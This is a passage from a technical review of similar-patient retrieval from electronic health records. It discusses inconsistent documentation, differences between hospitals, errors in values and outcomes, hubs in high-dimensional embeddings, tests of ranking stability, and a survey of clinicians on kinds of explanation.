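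Clinicians who review records for research know many of these problems and work around them. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) held 28 design sessions with nine researchers from seven cancer teams who were using a language model to extract facts from notes. The researchers trusted some sources more than others. One would take a diagnosis date only from a tissue sample or an operation, never from a doctor's note. Another found two conflicting answers in a single pathology report and trusted the diagnostic section over the clinical history. The latest note often contained everything they needed, unless it included outdated text copied from an earlier one.

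The participants saw differences in how doctors document as a main obstacle. Some doctors quoted whole reports from colleagues, while others included only fragments or mistyped them. Doctors often gave vague dates, such as "six months ago", and left out the reason for choosing a treatment. For genetic results, some pasted in a picture of the report, some named only the gene, and others gave the gene and the mutation. Only two of the 14 extraction tasks went smoothly.

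Sivaraman and colleagues studied data extraction, where participants could check an extracted fact against its source. A similarity search uses the same kind of notes with less supervision. A doctor looking at five retrieved patients sees no sign that the program missed a sixth because of an unusual abbreviation.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Developers can use an ontology, an organised list of medical concepts and their relationships, to translate different terms for the same thing into shared concepts. The result depends on how they do this. The table extends the septic shock example with patient C, who had sepsis, kidney injury and ventilation but normal blood pressure.

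| Patient | Original codes | Septic shock counted as sepsis | Septic shock split into sepsis and hypotension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, septic shock | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B, pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C, sepsis without shock | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Counting septic shock as sepsis moves A ahead of B, but it puts the milder case first. Splitting the diagnosis into its parts gives the right order. A careless mapping would discard the distinction between sepsis and septic shock, and keeping such distinctions is the advantage Jeon and colleagues saw in exact codes.

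Allam and colleagues describe a system that used MetaMap to find standard medical concepts in notes before comparing patients' visits by dynamic time warping. *MED-COPILOT* combines keywords with embeddings, partly so that differences in wording matter less. Researchers could test either approach directly by rewriting the same notes with different abbreviations and checking whether the program still retrieved the same patients. Neither source reports such a test, and it is unclear whether either approach gives clinicians better cases.

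A display could also show how often staff ran a test next to its result, for example "lactate 1.8, tested six times in 24 hours". The doctor could then see that patient H matched because of frequent testing. Research on measurement patterns supports showing these counts, but no study appears to have tested whether clinicians notice them or interpret them correctly. The counts would also add to screens that doctors already find crowded.

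Another option is to search again without the counts and indicators. If four of the five neighbours change, the original list depended mainly on how closely staff had watched the patient. Both lists could be useful, since the original shows patients who received similar attention and the new one shows patients with similar results. Removing a single measurement and searching again would show whether the list depended on that test.

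The closest evidence comes from Kudamala and colleagues, who removed counts from a predictor but did not retrieve any patients. Their experiment also shows that such information is hard to remove completely. Calculating a slope requires at least two tests, so they filled in missing slopes with the median. A slope exactly equal to the median is therefore a clue that the patient had at most one test. Lübberstedt and colleagues concealed which tests staff had ordered by filling in every value, but their model could still use the number and spacing of the days with measurements. A search meant to ignore monitoring would have to remove these traces as well.

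## What happens when records come from different hospitals, periods and patient groups?

Even within one hospital, doctors document the same illness differently. A case library that covers several hospitals or many years also combines records made with different software, laboratories and coding rules, so two patients can look similar mainly because they attended the same hospital in the same year.

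### Codes, units and length of history

Hospitals in many countries use ICD codes for diagnoses, but some have their own codes for laboratory tests. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a healthcare system can have tens of thousands of these local codes. The study involved six American institutions and one French one. Embeddings learned at a single institution captured how its own codes were related but failed to link them with codes elsewhere, so a search for similar patients based on these embeddings could miss that two patients at different institutions had the same test.

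Codes also change over time. American hospitals replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 in 2015. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) uses two datasets from the same institution that differ in both coding system and documentation style. Units differ between countries. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL, the unit common in the United States, is about 88 µmol/L, the unit common in Europe.

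Some hospitals simply record more. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of models for health records, found an average of 118.4 distinct events per year at Columbia University's medical centre and 28.6 at Stanford. An invented example with Jaccard similarity (shared codes divided by distinct codes) shows the effect. The query patient comes from a hospital that records little:

| Past patient | Codes | Shared with the query patient's 10 | Similarity |
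|---|---|---|---|
| Same illnesses, hospital that records more | 40 | 10 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Half the same illnesses, query patient's own hospital | 10 | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The program prefers the worse match because the two records are equally short.

A past patient can closely match a current one and still have a misleading outcome if treatment has changed since. Someone who died of Covid-19 pneumonia in April 2020 probably never received dexamethasone, which became standard treatment later that year. That death is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to a patient with the same oxygen level today.

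### Neighbours from the same hospital

In *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, a review of clustering in healthcare, Long (2026) warns that the source of the data can create groups that do not reflect real clinical differences. Such groups are hard to detect because there is no definitive outcome to check them against. The warning also applies to similar-patient displays, because neighbour searches, like clustering, depend on distances between patients.

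The clearest demonstrations come from medical images. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) tested whether a program could identify the hospital a tissue image came from, in one version by using the image's nearest neighbours. It concluded that hospital-specific features regularly dominated the distances between images, and that correcting for staining differences helped only slightly. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that embeddings of brain scans clustered by scanning site.

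No study appears to have run the neighbour test on patient trajectories. *SMI* (2026) comes closest, using records from many American intensive-care units. The researchers fitted a statistical model to one hospital's patient embeddings and measured how much worse the model fitted another hospital's. The average gap was 74.06 with embeddings from BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, and 50.77 with codes based on a medical ontology. The ontology seems to have reduced the differences between hospitals without removing them, although the size of the gap can also depend on the scale of the embeddings.

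### Comparing neighbours with the library

A developer can check for this problem by comparing the neighbours' hospitals and admission dates with those of the whole library. In this invented case, the query patient comes from hospital 1:

| | Whole library | 20 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 14 (70%) |
| Hospital 2 | 50% | 5 (25%) |
| Hospital 3 | 30% | 1 (5%) |
| Admitted before 2016 | 40% | 1 (5%) |

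If the hospital made no difference, about four of the 20 neighbours would come from hospital 1, and chance alone would produce 14 or more from there about twice in a million searches. But there may be a good clinical reason for so many to come from one hospital, for example if only hospital 1 performs liver transplants and the query patient has had one. The developer should repeat the comparison for many query patients, and compare each one's neighbours with library patients who have the same main diagnosis.

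*Evaluation of data processing pipelines on real-world electronic health records data* (Pikoula, Kallis and colleagues, 2023) divides the variation in a feature among a patient's neighbours by the variation in the whole group. The paper applies this ratio to clinical features, but it would also work for hospitals. Here, 30% of the neighbours come from a different hospital than the query patient, compared with 80% of the library, so the ratio is 30/80, or about 38%. A ratio near 100% would mean that the hospital had no influence, and a ratio near 0% would mean that nearly all the neighbours came from the query patient's hospital. The same comparison could show whether *MED-COPILOT*, whose library is half simulated, returns simulated patients too often.

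Neighbours from the same hospital and recent years can be useful because they probably received the care that the query patient will get. They are a problem when they rank above patients with a more similar illness because their records were kept in a similar way. Showing the hospital and year beside each case would let a doctor consider both possibilities.

Zheng also suggests monitoring the retrieved groups over time. If new patients start to match different groups than before, or outcomes within a group change, the model may need retraining. He expects this to reveal problems earlier than monitoring the average risk score, but he has not tested it.

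### Weighting different kinds of data

A program that combines different kinds of data also has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose it calculates one distance for static data, such as age and chronic illnesses, and another for time series, such as hourly blood pressure:

| Past patient | Static data | Time series | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.32** |
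| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.35** | 0.41 |

With equal weights, B is nearer. If static data have a weight of 0.7, A's distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, and A is nearer. The order changes when the static weight passes about 0.57.

If A recovered and B died, the developer's choice of weights determines which outcome the doctor sees first. A doctor who cannot see the weights does not know whether "most similar" means a similar kind of person or a similar course of illness. Showing the two distances separately would solve this and take up little space.

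The stated weights can also be misleading. If static distances in the library range from 0 to 1 but time-series distances range only from 0.4 to 0.5, the static data will largely determine the ranking even with equal weights. Clinical notes can similarly dominate embeddings because, as Zheng points out, they contain far more information per patient than structured data.

Pikoula and colleagues measured this hidden weighting in about 30,000 British patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They combined the same 16 features, some numerical and some categorical, in four ways. With one method, neighbours varied 28% as much in lung function as patients in general, and 64% as much in type of treatment. With a neural network, the figures were 69% for lung function and 5% for treatment. The first method therefore matched patients mainly on lung function, and the network mainly on treatment.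 When the researchers used the four methods to sort patients into groups, some pairs of methods disagreed about more than 40% of the patients.

Two respiratory consultants then ranked the best match from each method for 125 patients, without knowing which method had produced each match. The method that best balanced numerical and categorical features ranked first most often, in 56% of cases on average. The consultants agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, so their preference is a rough guide.

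### When no past patient is close

A search for the five nearest patients always returns five, even if none of them is very similar. Suppose two random patients in a library are typically 0.70 apart. A man with ordinary pneumonia has five neighbours at distances of 0.08 to 0.11, while a woman with a rare muscle disease has five at 0.55 to 0.60. Her neighbours are hardly more similar to her than random patients, but the clinician sees five patients in the same layout in both cases.

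This is even harder to notice in larger groups. Wang and colleagues gave all 100 neighbours equal weight in their main experiment. If a library contained 12 patients with the woman's disease, at least 88 of the 100 neighbours would not have it. They also describe a version that gives closer patients more weight, but this helps little when all the neighbours are about equally far away. Zheng considers poor coverage of rare patients one of the most common unnoticed failures of similarity-based prediction.

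One solution is a distance threshold, which counts every patient within a set distance as a neighbour instead of selecting a fixed number. *Patient similarity* (2020), a review of methods, describes systems that use one. The man might then have thousands of neighbours and the woman none. If too few patients qualify, the program can show none and display the reason, much as in Zheng's proposal.

The threshold is hard to set because, as Pikoula and colleagues note, distances between patients tend to become almost equal as the number of features grows, so a threshold may not separate good matches from bad ones. A developer could instead calculate how far each library patient is from that patient's own nearest neighbour. The display could then still show the doctor the similar cases, with a warning such as "The closest past patient is further away than for 97% of patients."

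A program can also refuse to show cases more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 10% of patients belong to an ethnic minority with few members in the library. If the program refuses for 23% of these patients and 3% of the rest, its overall refusal rate is only 5%. Developers should therefore report refusals and typical distances for each group separately.

Without a threshold, patients from a small group may get neighbours from the large one, like the men with arthritis whose neighbours were mostly women. Depending on the outcome, this could mislead a doctor if the illness or usual treatment differs between the groups. Searching only within the patient's own group avoids that, but the neighbours will be fewer or less similar. Their outcomes will still reflect past care if doctors used to treat that group later or less intensively. Long warns that clustering can encode existing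 inequalities, and retrieved cases could do the same.

### Moving a model to another hospital

In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next entry in records from a Boston hospital (2008 to 2019), then applied it to patients at the University of Chicago (March 2020 to March 2022). Both hospitals' data were in the same format. A separate program flagged patients whose embeddings were unusual compared with those of Boston patients, which included 9% of Boston test patients and 48% of Chicago test patients.

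In Boston, 87% of the flagged patients were in intensive care within a day of admission, compared with 8% of the others. In Chicago, the figures were 20% and 9%. Record length may explain much of this difference. First-day records averaged 62 items for unflagged Boston patients, 467 for flagged Boston patients, and 405 for Chicago patients overall. Burkhart and colleagues did not retrieve neighbours, but a search of the Boston records could well match an ordinary Chicago patient with a Boston patient in intensive care. A display that withheld cases for flagged patients would have withheld them almost half the time.

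Race does not seem to explain the flags. African American patients made up 17% of the Boston test patients and 65% of those in Chicago, but within Chicago their share was nearly the same among flagged (64%) and unflagged (66%) patients.

The researchers also used the embeddings to predict four outcomes, and the table gives the AUROC for each. Fine-tuning means training the network further to predict one outcome.

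| Outcome | Boston, original embeddings | Chicago, original embeddings | Chicago, fine-tuned in Boston | Chicago, also fine-tuned in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death transferred well, but predictions of admission to intensive care were hardly better than guessing. Burkhart and colleagues point out that admission depends on local policy and free beds, whereas death is recorded clearly everywhere. The Chicago data also come from the pandemic, so the study cannot separate the effect of a new hospital from that of a new period.

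Other studies also find that models lose accuracy on data from other hospitals. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports an average AUROC of about 0.65 on three outside intensive-care datasets without retraining. In *FoMoH*, a model trained at Stanford did worse at Columbia than the same type of model trained at Columbia. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* is the most relevant to retrieval because its model receives summaries of similar patients. At a second hospital, that model scored 0.784, while a simpler model trained on local data scored 0.823. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from retrieving patients who were poor matches.

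Some models transfer better to new data. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes a system for detecting self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. Its PR-AUC was 0.887 at the hospital where researchers developed it, 0.881 there in later years and 0.884 at a second hospital, but 0.816 at a third. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that was trained with German diagnosis codes and then tested on two outside datasets. Accuracy was lower overall, but predictions of kidney and metabolic complications transferred best, which makes sense because laboratory results reflect those complications directly.

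Patients with identical embeddings can have different risks of death at two hospitals if one hospital has a larger share of severely ill patients. In an invented example, 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of other patients at each hospital have a certain embedding. The risk of death is 40% for severely ill patients and 5% for the others.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, among all patients | 50% | 20% |
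| Severely ill, among patients with this embedding | 80% | 50% |
| Died, among patients with this embedding | 33% | 22.5% |

The illness is equally dangerous at both hospitals, but a doctor at hospital 2 who saw neighbours from hospital 1 would overestimate the risk. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points. They prove that, under their assumptions, comparing hospitals cannot establish whether the illness behaves the same way at each, because outcome rates can differ or agree whether or not the biology is the same. Tests that every patient receives can help answer this question, because doctors do not choose who is tested.

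### Common data models and retraining

A common data model gives every hospital the same table structure, names and units, which removes some false differences between their records. It is a sensible first step for any shared library. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found that over 20% of medical codes did not match between its training data and Stanford's. Once the codes were aligned and a few Stanford examples were added, its model predicted new diagnoses better in nearly all comparisons than a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients.

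However, alignment has limits. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) applied a New York model to Stanford data and had to drop every concept missing from the model's vocabulary. Automatic mapping also makes mistakes. The method of Zhou and colleagues ranked the correct standard code first for 74.2% of local laboratory codes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, compared with 62.2% for the next best method. A person would still have to correct about a quarter of the codes.

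Shared categories can also be too broad. The format in Burkhart and colleagues' study was designed for intensive care, but their version treated potassium measured in whole blood and in serum as the same test. The distinction can help a doctor tell a dangerous potassium level from a false alarm. Hospitals also differ in how often staff order tests and whom they send to intensive care. A common format can't remove these differences, which probably explain why so many Chicago patients still looked unusual.

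Retraining on local data helps more. It raised the AUROC of *PULSE-ICU* by 0.20 to 0.25, and that of the model with retrieved patients from 0.784 to 0.861. In Chicago, training on only 5% of the patients greatly improved predictions of intensive care and ventilation. Predictions of death and long stays became slightly worse, possibly because those patients were first admitted in the opening five weeks of the pandemic.

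These gains are in prediction, and none of the studies checked whether retraining also produced better neighbours. A hospital that retrains the network also has to decide whose patients to keep in the library. Local patients had similar care and documentation, but a single hospital may have treated only two people with a rare disease. A library pooled across hospitals has more of them, but it also introduces differences between hospitals. One compromise is to search local patients first and include other hospitals only when no local patient is close enough, with the hospital and year marked on each case.

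## How do errors in the data change which patients are retrieved?

Hospitals that share a format and retrain their models still search records that contain errors. A sensor can slip, someone can put a decimal point in the wrong place, and a coder can enter a diagnosis that the patient never had. Vital signs also change from minute to minute, so two correct readings can differ. These problems affect a search for similar patients in different ways:

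| Problem | Distances | Ranking | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or time in the query patient's record | Can change for every past patient | The whole list can change | Patients who resemble the error |
| Wrong value or time in one past patient's record | Change for that patient | That patient drops out or wrongly appears | A good case missing, or an odd one among the rest |
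| Wrong outcome for a past patient | Stay the same, unless the network learned from that outcome | Usually stays the same | A suitable patient with the wrong ending |
| Normal variation in the query patient | Change slightly | Patients at similar distances swap places | Different cases, perhaps with different outcomes |

### Wrong values and times

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a slipped bladder catheter can record a temperature of 32 °C. In an invented example, the query patient has an infection, takes 26 breaths a minute and has a true temperature of 38.6 °C. The program divides each difference between patients by the standard deviation, which is 5 breaths a minute for breathing rate and 1 °C for temperature, and adds the results.

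| Past patient | Breaths per minute | Temperature | Distance, true temperature | Distance, slipped sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, infection | 25 | 38.2 °C | 0.2 + 0.4 = **0.6** | 0.2 + 6.2 = 6.4 |
| B, cooled after cardiac arrest | 14 | 34.0 °C | 2.4 + 4.6 = 7.0 | 2.4 + 2.0 = **4.4** |

The error puts B first. A check for impossible values would not catch it, because doctors sometimes cool patients to 32 °C on purpose.

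An extreme error in one past patient's record can change the distances between other patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have an average weight of 80 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg, and someone enters one patient's weight as 800 kg. The standard deviation rises to 27 kg. If differences in weight are divided by the standard deviation, weight then counts only a little more than half as much in every comparison between the other patients. Scaling from 0 to 1, as in the Singapore model, is more sensitive to such errors. If the true weights run from 40 to 160 kg, the error puts everyone else in the bottom 16% of the scale.

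Wrong times are harder to spot. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records the scheduled time of 8:00. A past patient's timeline then shows the information at 8:00, but if the query patient's task is entered with the same delay, a live search at 10:00 can't find it because the nurse hasn't entered it yet.

Range checks miss many errors. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* reports that 99.98% of HbA1c results at a Florida health system were plausible, but the check accepted almost anything between 2.5% and 25%. An HbA1c of 6% typed as 9% would pass. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* describes a group that used an algorithm to remove implausible heights and weights, then found that about 5% of the weights were still wrong.

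In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026) compared the records of 27 ventilated children with other measurements. Charted heart rates typically differed from the continuous monitor's by 11.4 beats per minute, and in one case by 87. Records of continuous drug infusions matched the bedside pumps about 31% of the time. The record and the pump reading could be up to 24 hours apart, so some doses may have changed in between. Still, a display that lists past patients' treatments could well repeat errors in their records.

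The number of false readings also depends on the device. *Remote Home Monitoring of Continuous Vital Sign Measurements by Wearables* followed 20 patients at home after bowel surgery and found that a median of 15.6% of heart-rate data and 21.8% of breathing-rate data were artefacts. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* reports well under 1% for a patch worn after surgery, although the two studies may have counted artefacts differently.

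### Wrong outcomes

Suppose 10% of the outcomes in a case library are wrong and the errors are independent. A display of five patients then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of showing at least one wrong outcome and an 8% chance of showing two or more. If the errors cluster, for example because one hospital codes badly, fewer displays contain an error, but those that do tend to contain several.

The error rate can also depend on which outcome the record shows. In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared 37,651 records from a Dublin maternity hospital with the diabetes team's own database. They treated that database as correct. Only 3.5% of the records were wrong about gestational diabetes, but the share was much higher among women whose record said they had it. The last column assumes independent errors:

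| Five women on the display | Chance that each outcome is wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 3.5% | 17% |
| All recorded as not having diabetes | 1.7% | 8% |
| All recorded as having diabetes | 18.5% | 64% |

An outcome-matched display for a woman with a positive prediction would show patients from the last group, so nearly two in three such displays would contain a mistake. Diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease may be about as unreliable. *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk* checked billing codes against clinical notes and confirmed 82% of the diagnoses for which the notes were conclusive.

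Yet these errors barely affected the prediction model of Germaine and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.817 whether they trained it on the raw records or only on those that agreed with the team's database. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a share e of outcomes is wrong in both directions, a group with a true risk r will have this recorded rate:

recorded rate = e + (1 − 2e) × r

If each recorded outcome has a 10% chance of being wrong, true risks of 10% and 30% become 18% and 34%. Both estimates are too high, but their order is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. A developer who knows the error rate can also calculate the true risks, but a doctor can't use that correction to identify which of five displayed outcomes is wrong.

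If 10% of people have a disease and a test misses 10% of them, only 1% of all results are wrong, but anyone with a negative result could be among those missed. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes".

Averaging does not protect against errors that follow a pattern. If doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women, both a model and a group of similar women will understate the risk. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) found that most studies report substantial harm from untreated label errors, in one case after researchers flipped only 2% of the labels on chest X-rays. The result from Dublin may therefore be unusually favourable. It came from a large dataset, and the researchers compared the two models only on women whose two records agreed. Errors in the test records mattered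 more. Including them left the AUROC of the model trained on matching records almost unchanged, at 0.814, but lowered its average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, from 0.450 to 0.395.

### Why distances become nearly equal

Even without errors, a search that compares many features can produce an unstable ranking. A distance adds up the differences between two patients, and with hundreds of features the large and small differences tend to balance out, just as the average of 300 dice rolls varies far less than the average of three. Many patients can therefore end up at similar distances, so small changes in the data can reorder them.

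In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) shows mathematically that the typical distance between random points grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, while the spread of distances stays about the same. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. When each point had 300 coordinates, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. For these points, the average distance rises from about 2.3 with 3 coordinates to 24.5 with 300, but the standard deviation is about 1 in both cases.

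Relative contrast measures how far the nearest point stands out:

relative contrast = (farthest distance − nearest distance) / nearest distance

If the nearest patient is at a distance of 1 from the query patient and the farthest is at 5, the contrast (the difference between the two distances divided by the smaller one) is 4. If the distances are 21 and 28, the contrast is 0.33, and a small change in the query patient's values can easily make a different patient the nearest.

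Random points exaggerate the problem because a patient's measurements are related to one another. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) estimated that a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features had an intrinsic dimensionality of about 22, meaning that about 22 numbers could describe most of the differences between its records. Distances between patients can therefore remain informative. In *OC-Distill*, for example, the diagnoses of neighbours overlapped slightly more than those of random pairs, whether one, three or five neighbours were used.

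### Patients who appear everywhere

Radovanović and colleagues also studied N_k(x), the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average across all points is always k, but some points, called hubs, have a far higher count, and others, called antihubs, have a count that is low or zero.

Skewness measures this imbalance. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 random points, it was 0.12 with 3 features, 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100. Across 50 real datasets, those with more features usually had more skewed counts. A diabetes dataset with 8 features had a skewness of 0.56, and the heart-rhythm dataset had a skewness of 1.98.

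Hubs form because a point slightly closer than others to the centre of the data is also slightly closer to almost every other point. In a case library, a hub could be a patient whose results are all near average. Doctors might see that patient beside many unrelated alarms and never see an antihub, even if its case is instructive. If the hub's recorded outcome is wrong, the mistake appears on many displays.

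A learned embedding can reduce the problem if it condenses a record into a few meaningful dimensions, but many embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs in every image and music embedding it tested. Even in the least affected embedding, the top 1% of points appeared in lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. Compressing the data afterwards may not help much, because Radovanović and colleagues found that standard methods left skewness almost unchanged until few features remained, at which point the compression may also discard useful information.

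How a network builds the embedding also affects which items are retrieved. *HypRAG* (2026) searched 100,000 text passages with 6,980 queries, retrieving ten passages for each. With one way of summarising a passage, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved. At least 30% had to go unused because the searches returned only 69,800 results in total, but the embedding caused the rest. Another method cut skewness to a quarter of its value under ordinary averaging. These experiments used pictures, music and text, and hubs in embeddings of patient trajectories still need to be measured.

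Developers can correct for hubs in two main ways. Centring shifts the data so that points near the middle have no advantage, and scaling penalises candidates that are close to many queries. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied a scaling method to two text embeddings and reduced skewness from 0.99 to 0.88 in one and from 1.09 to 0.52 in the other. But the quality of the shortest lists fell, which matters when a display shows only a few patients. A distance threshold also avoids hubs, according to Radovanović and colleagues, though it may return no patients.

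### Testing whether the list is stable

A developer can test whether the search still retrieves the same patients when the query patient's values are changed within measurement error. For children in intensive care, the differences that Pham and colleagues found suggest realistic changes of about 11 beats per minute for heart rate, 2 breaths per minute for breathing rate and 8 mm Hg for systolic pressure measured by cuff. These figures include charting differences as well as instrument error, which is appropriate because the search uses charted values.

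Suppose the original neighbours are A, B, C, D and E, and the new search returns A, B, C, F and G. Three of the five remain, so the stability is 60%. Jaccard similarity would give 3/7, or 43%, so a developer has to state which measure they used. After 100 such searches, the display could show how often each patient stayed on the list, and it should also show how much the mix of outcomes on the list changed. The instability affects what the doctor would conclude if D and E died while F and G survived, but it hardly matters if all four survived.

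Lopez Fune ran a test of this kind on 500 random points and found that the overlap between lists fell sharply as the number of dimensions grew. He also describes a simpler warning sign, a small gap between the similarity scores of the top candidates. If two patients score 0.912 and 0.909, their order reverses when noise lowers the first score by 0.002 and raises the second by 0.002.

Other researchers have perturbed time series or patient data without testing whether the neighbours change. *CoLaX* (2026) scores which parts of a time series led to a classification. After noise was added, the ranking of those parts correlated with the original at 0.99 on average. After shifts in time, the correlation was still 0.96, but the overlap between the top-ranked parts was only 0.72. These figures may overstate the method's stability, because the test excluded every change that altered the model's prediction.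 *Qluster* describes a procedure that adds noise to patient data or resamples the patients, then measures how much the resulting clusters overlap. No equivalent test seems to have been published for the neighbours of real patient trajectories, although it would only require repeated searches.

### What the remedies remove

Smoothing works well against brief errors. If a monitor records heart rates of 88, 90, 0, 91 and 89 in five minutes, the average is 72 but the median is 89. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* describes an American intensive-care collection that stores five-minute medians of its monitor readings. Taking the median would also erase a real pause in the heartbeat that lasted a minute. For slipped temperature sensors, Albu and colleagues suggest using the highest reading in a window of, say, 24 hours, which would also hide a real recent drop in temperature.

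A robust distance limits how much one value can count. If each difference is capped at three standard deviations, patient A's distance with the slipped sensor becomes 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, and A is again nearer than B. But if one standard deviation of lactate is 2 and the query patient has a lactate of 2, past patients with lactates of 8 and 15 both get the capped difference of 3, although the second is in much greater danger. Allam and colleagues mention a measure that tolerates noise in both the values and the order of events, but its developers had given only examples of how it works.

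Retrieving more patients (a larger k) dilutes the effect of one bad record but also brings in less similar patients. It does not help if the error is in the query patient's own record, because all the neighbours may then match the error.

Cleaning the library loses the least detail, but checking every chart takes too long. Developers could start with the hubs, the patients displayed most often, since the top 1% of patients may fill more than 4% of display places. Albu and colleagues warn against manual corrections that a program cannot repeat for new patients. If staff correct the readings from every slipped sensor in the library by hand, a live patient with a slipped sensor will have no true counterpart in the library. For errors in recorded outcomes, Nagaraj and colleagues train models on many plausible corrected versions of the data to flag the predictions most likely to be wrong. A display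 could flag doubtful cases in a similar way.

### Odd neighbours as a warning

A badly matched case can also help a doctor find an error. If the woman with an infection appears beside patients whom doctors cooled after cardiac arrest, her doctor has good reason to check the thermometer, and a risk score alone would not provide that reason. *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* notes that anaesthetists ignore a flat heart trace from a loose electrode when the blood pressure is normal, but that researchers lose this context once the data are stored. A bedside display shows the stored data to someone who still has the context.

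Reading individual records can reveal errors in the library too. Albu and colleagues recommend checking the sequence of events in a random sample of admissions, because this can expose problems that automated tests miss. A doctor might similarly notice that a past patient attended a clinic a month after their recorded death.

This benefit depends on the display showing the values behind the match and on the doctor having time to question them. She is also more likely to catch large errors than small ones. A heart rate that is wrong by 11 beats per minute may replace two of the five neighbours with equally believable patients, and nothing on the screen would look odd. If the doctor does find an error, the program should let her correct the value and search again. The hospital should also recalculate the risk, because the model probably used the same wrong value.

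## What do clinicians want from similar cases?

An odd neighbour can help a doctor notice an error only if the doctor reads the list of similar patients, and it is uncertain how many would. Most studies of clinicians' preferences have compared other kinds of explanation, and a 2025 survey that included similar patients gave mixed results.

### A survey of 32 clinicians

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, recruited 32 practitioners in the United States through Upwork, a site for freelance work. Of these, 25 were nurses and three were physicians. A language model trained on admission notes from MIMIC, the American intensive-care database, predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation:

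| Explanation | What the participant saw | First choice of |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | The three main reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4 | 15 |
| LIME | Influential words, in one colour for death and another for survival | 12 |
| Similar patients | Three past admission notes, with matching terms in orange and others in blue | At most 5 |
| Attention highlights | The 30% of words to which the network gave most weight | 0 |

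The figure for similar patients is 32 minus the other three figures. The program searched with a separately trained embedding. It retrieved only patients whose outcomes matched the model's prediction, so none of the patients shown contradicted the model.

Participants found trust the hardest thing to increase with any type of explanation, but many more said that similar patients and free-text rationales increased it than said so of either kind of highlighting. For each of the four types of explanation, more than half thought it broadened their perspective. Yet they ranked similar patients last for use in real clinical settings, with an average rank that Hou and Wang report as 4 out of 4. That figure may be rounded, because an exact average of 4 would mean that all 32 participants ranked similar patients last, which is hard to reconcile with participants' first choices.

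Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians strongly prefer explanations that replicate clinical reasoning, such as similar patients and free-text rationales. Their data support this only for free-text rationales, and even those were the first choice of slightly less than half the participants. If participants had chosen explanations because they resembled clinical reasoning, similar patients should have been preferred to LIME, which only colours words. The results better support the more modest conclusion that these clinicians valued past patients as evidence but did not want to work with them in this form. The gain in trust is also hard to interpret, because the model's macro F1 was only 0.66 and the survey did not test whether participants trusted it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

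The low rank may partly reflect a poor search. Hou and Wang had trouble training the search because they had no labelled examples of similar patients. Fourteen participants thought the similar-patient explanations could be better. Some wanted closer matches, especially in the patient's main complaint, and one objected that the colours highlighted drugs that had little to do with the outcome. Another asked for fewer abbreviations. Another pointed out that one note mentioned a "cardiac arrest" and another a "PEA arrest", which is a type of cardiac arrest, and suggested that consistent wording would help the program find similar patients. Still, nine participants liked the colours, and seven thought similar patients would help with tasks such as diagnosis or planning treatment.

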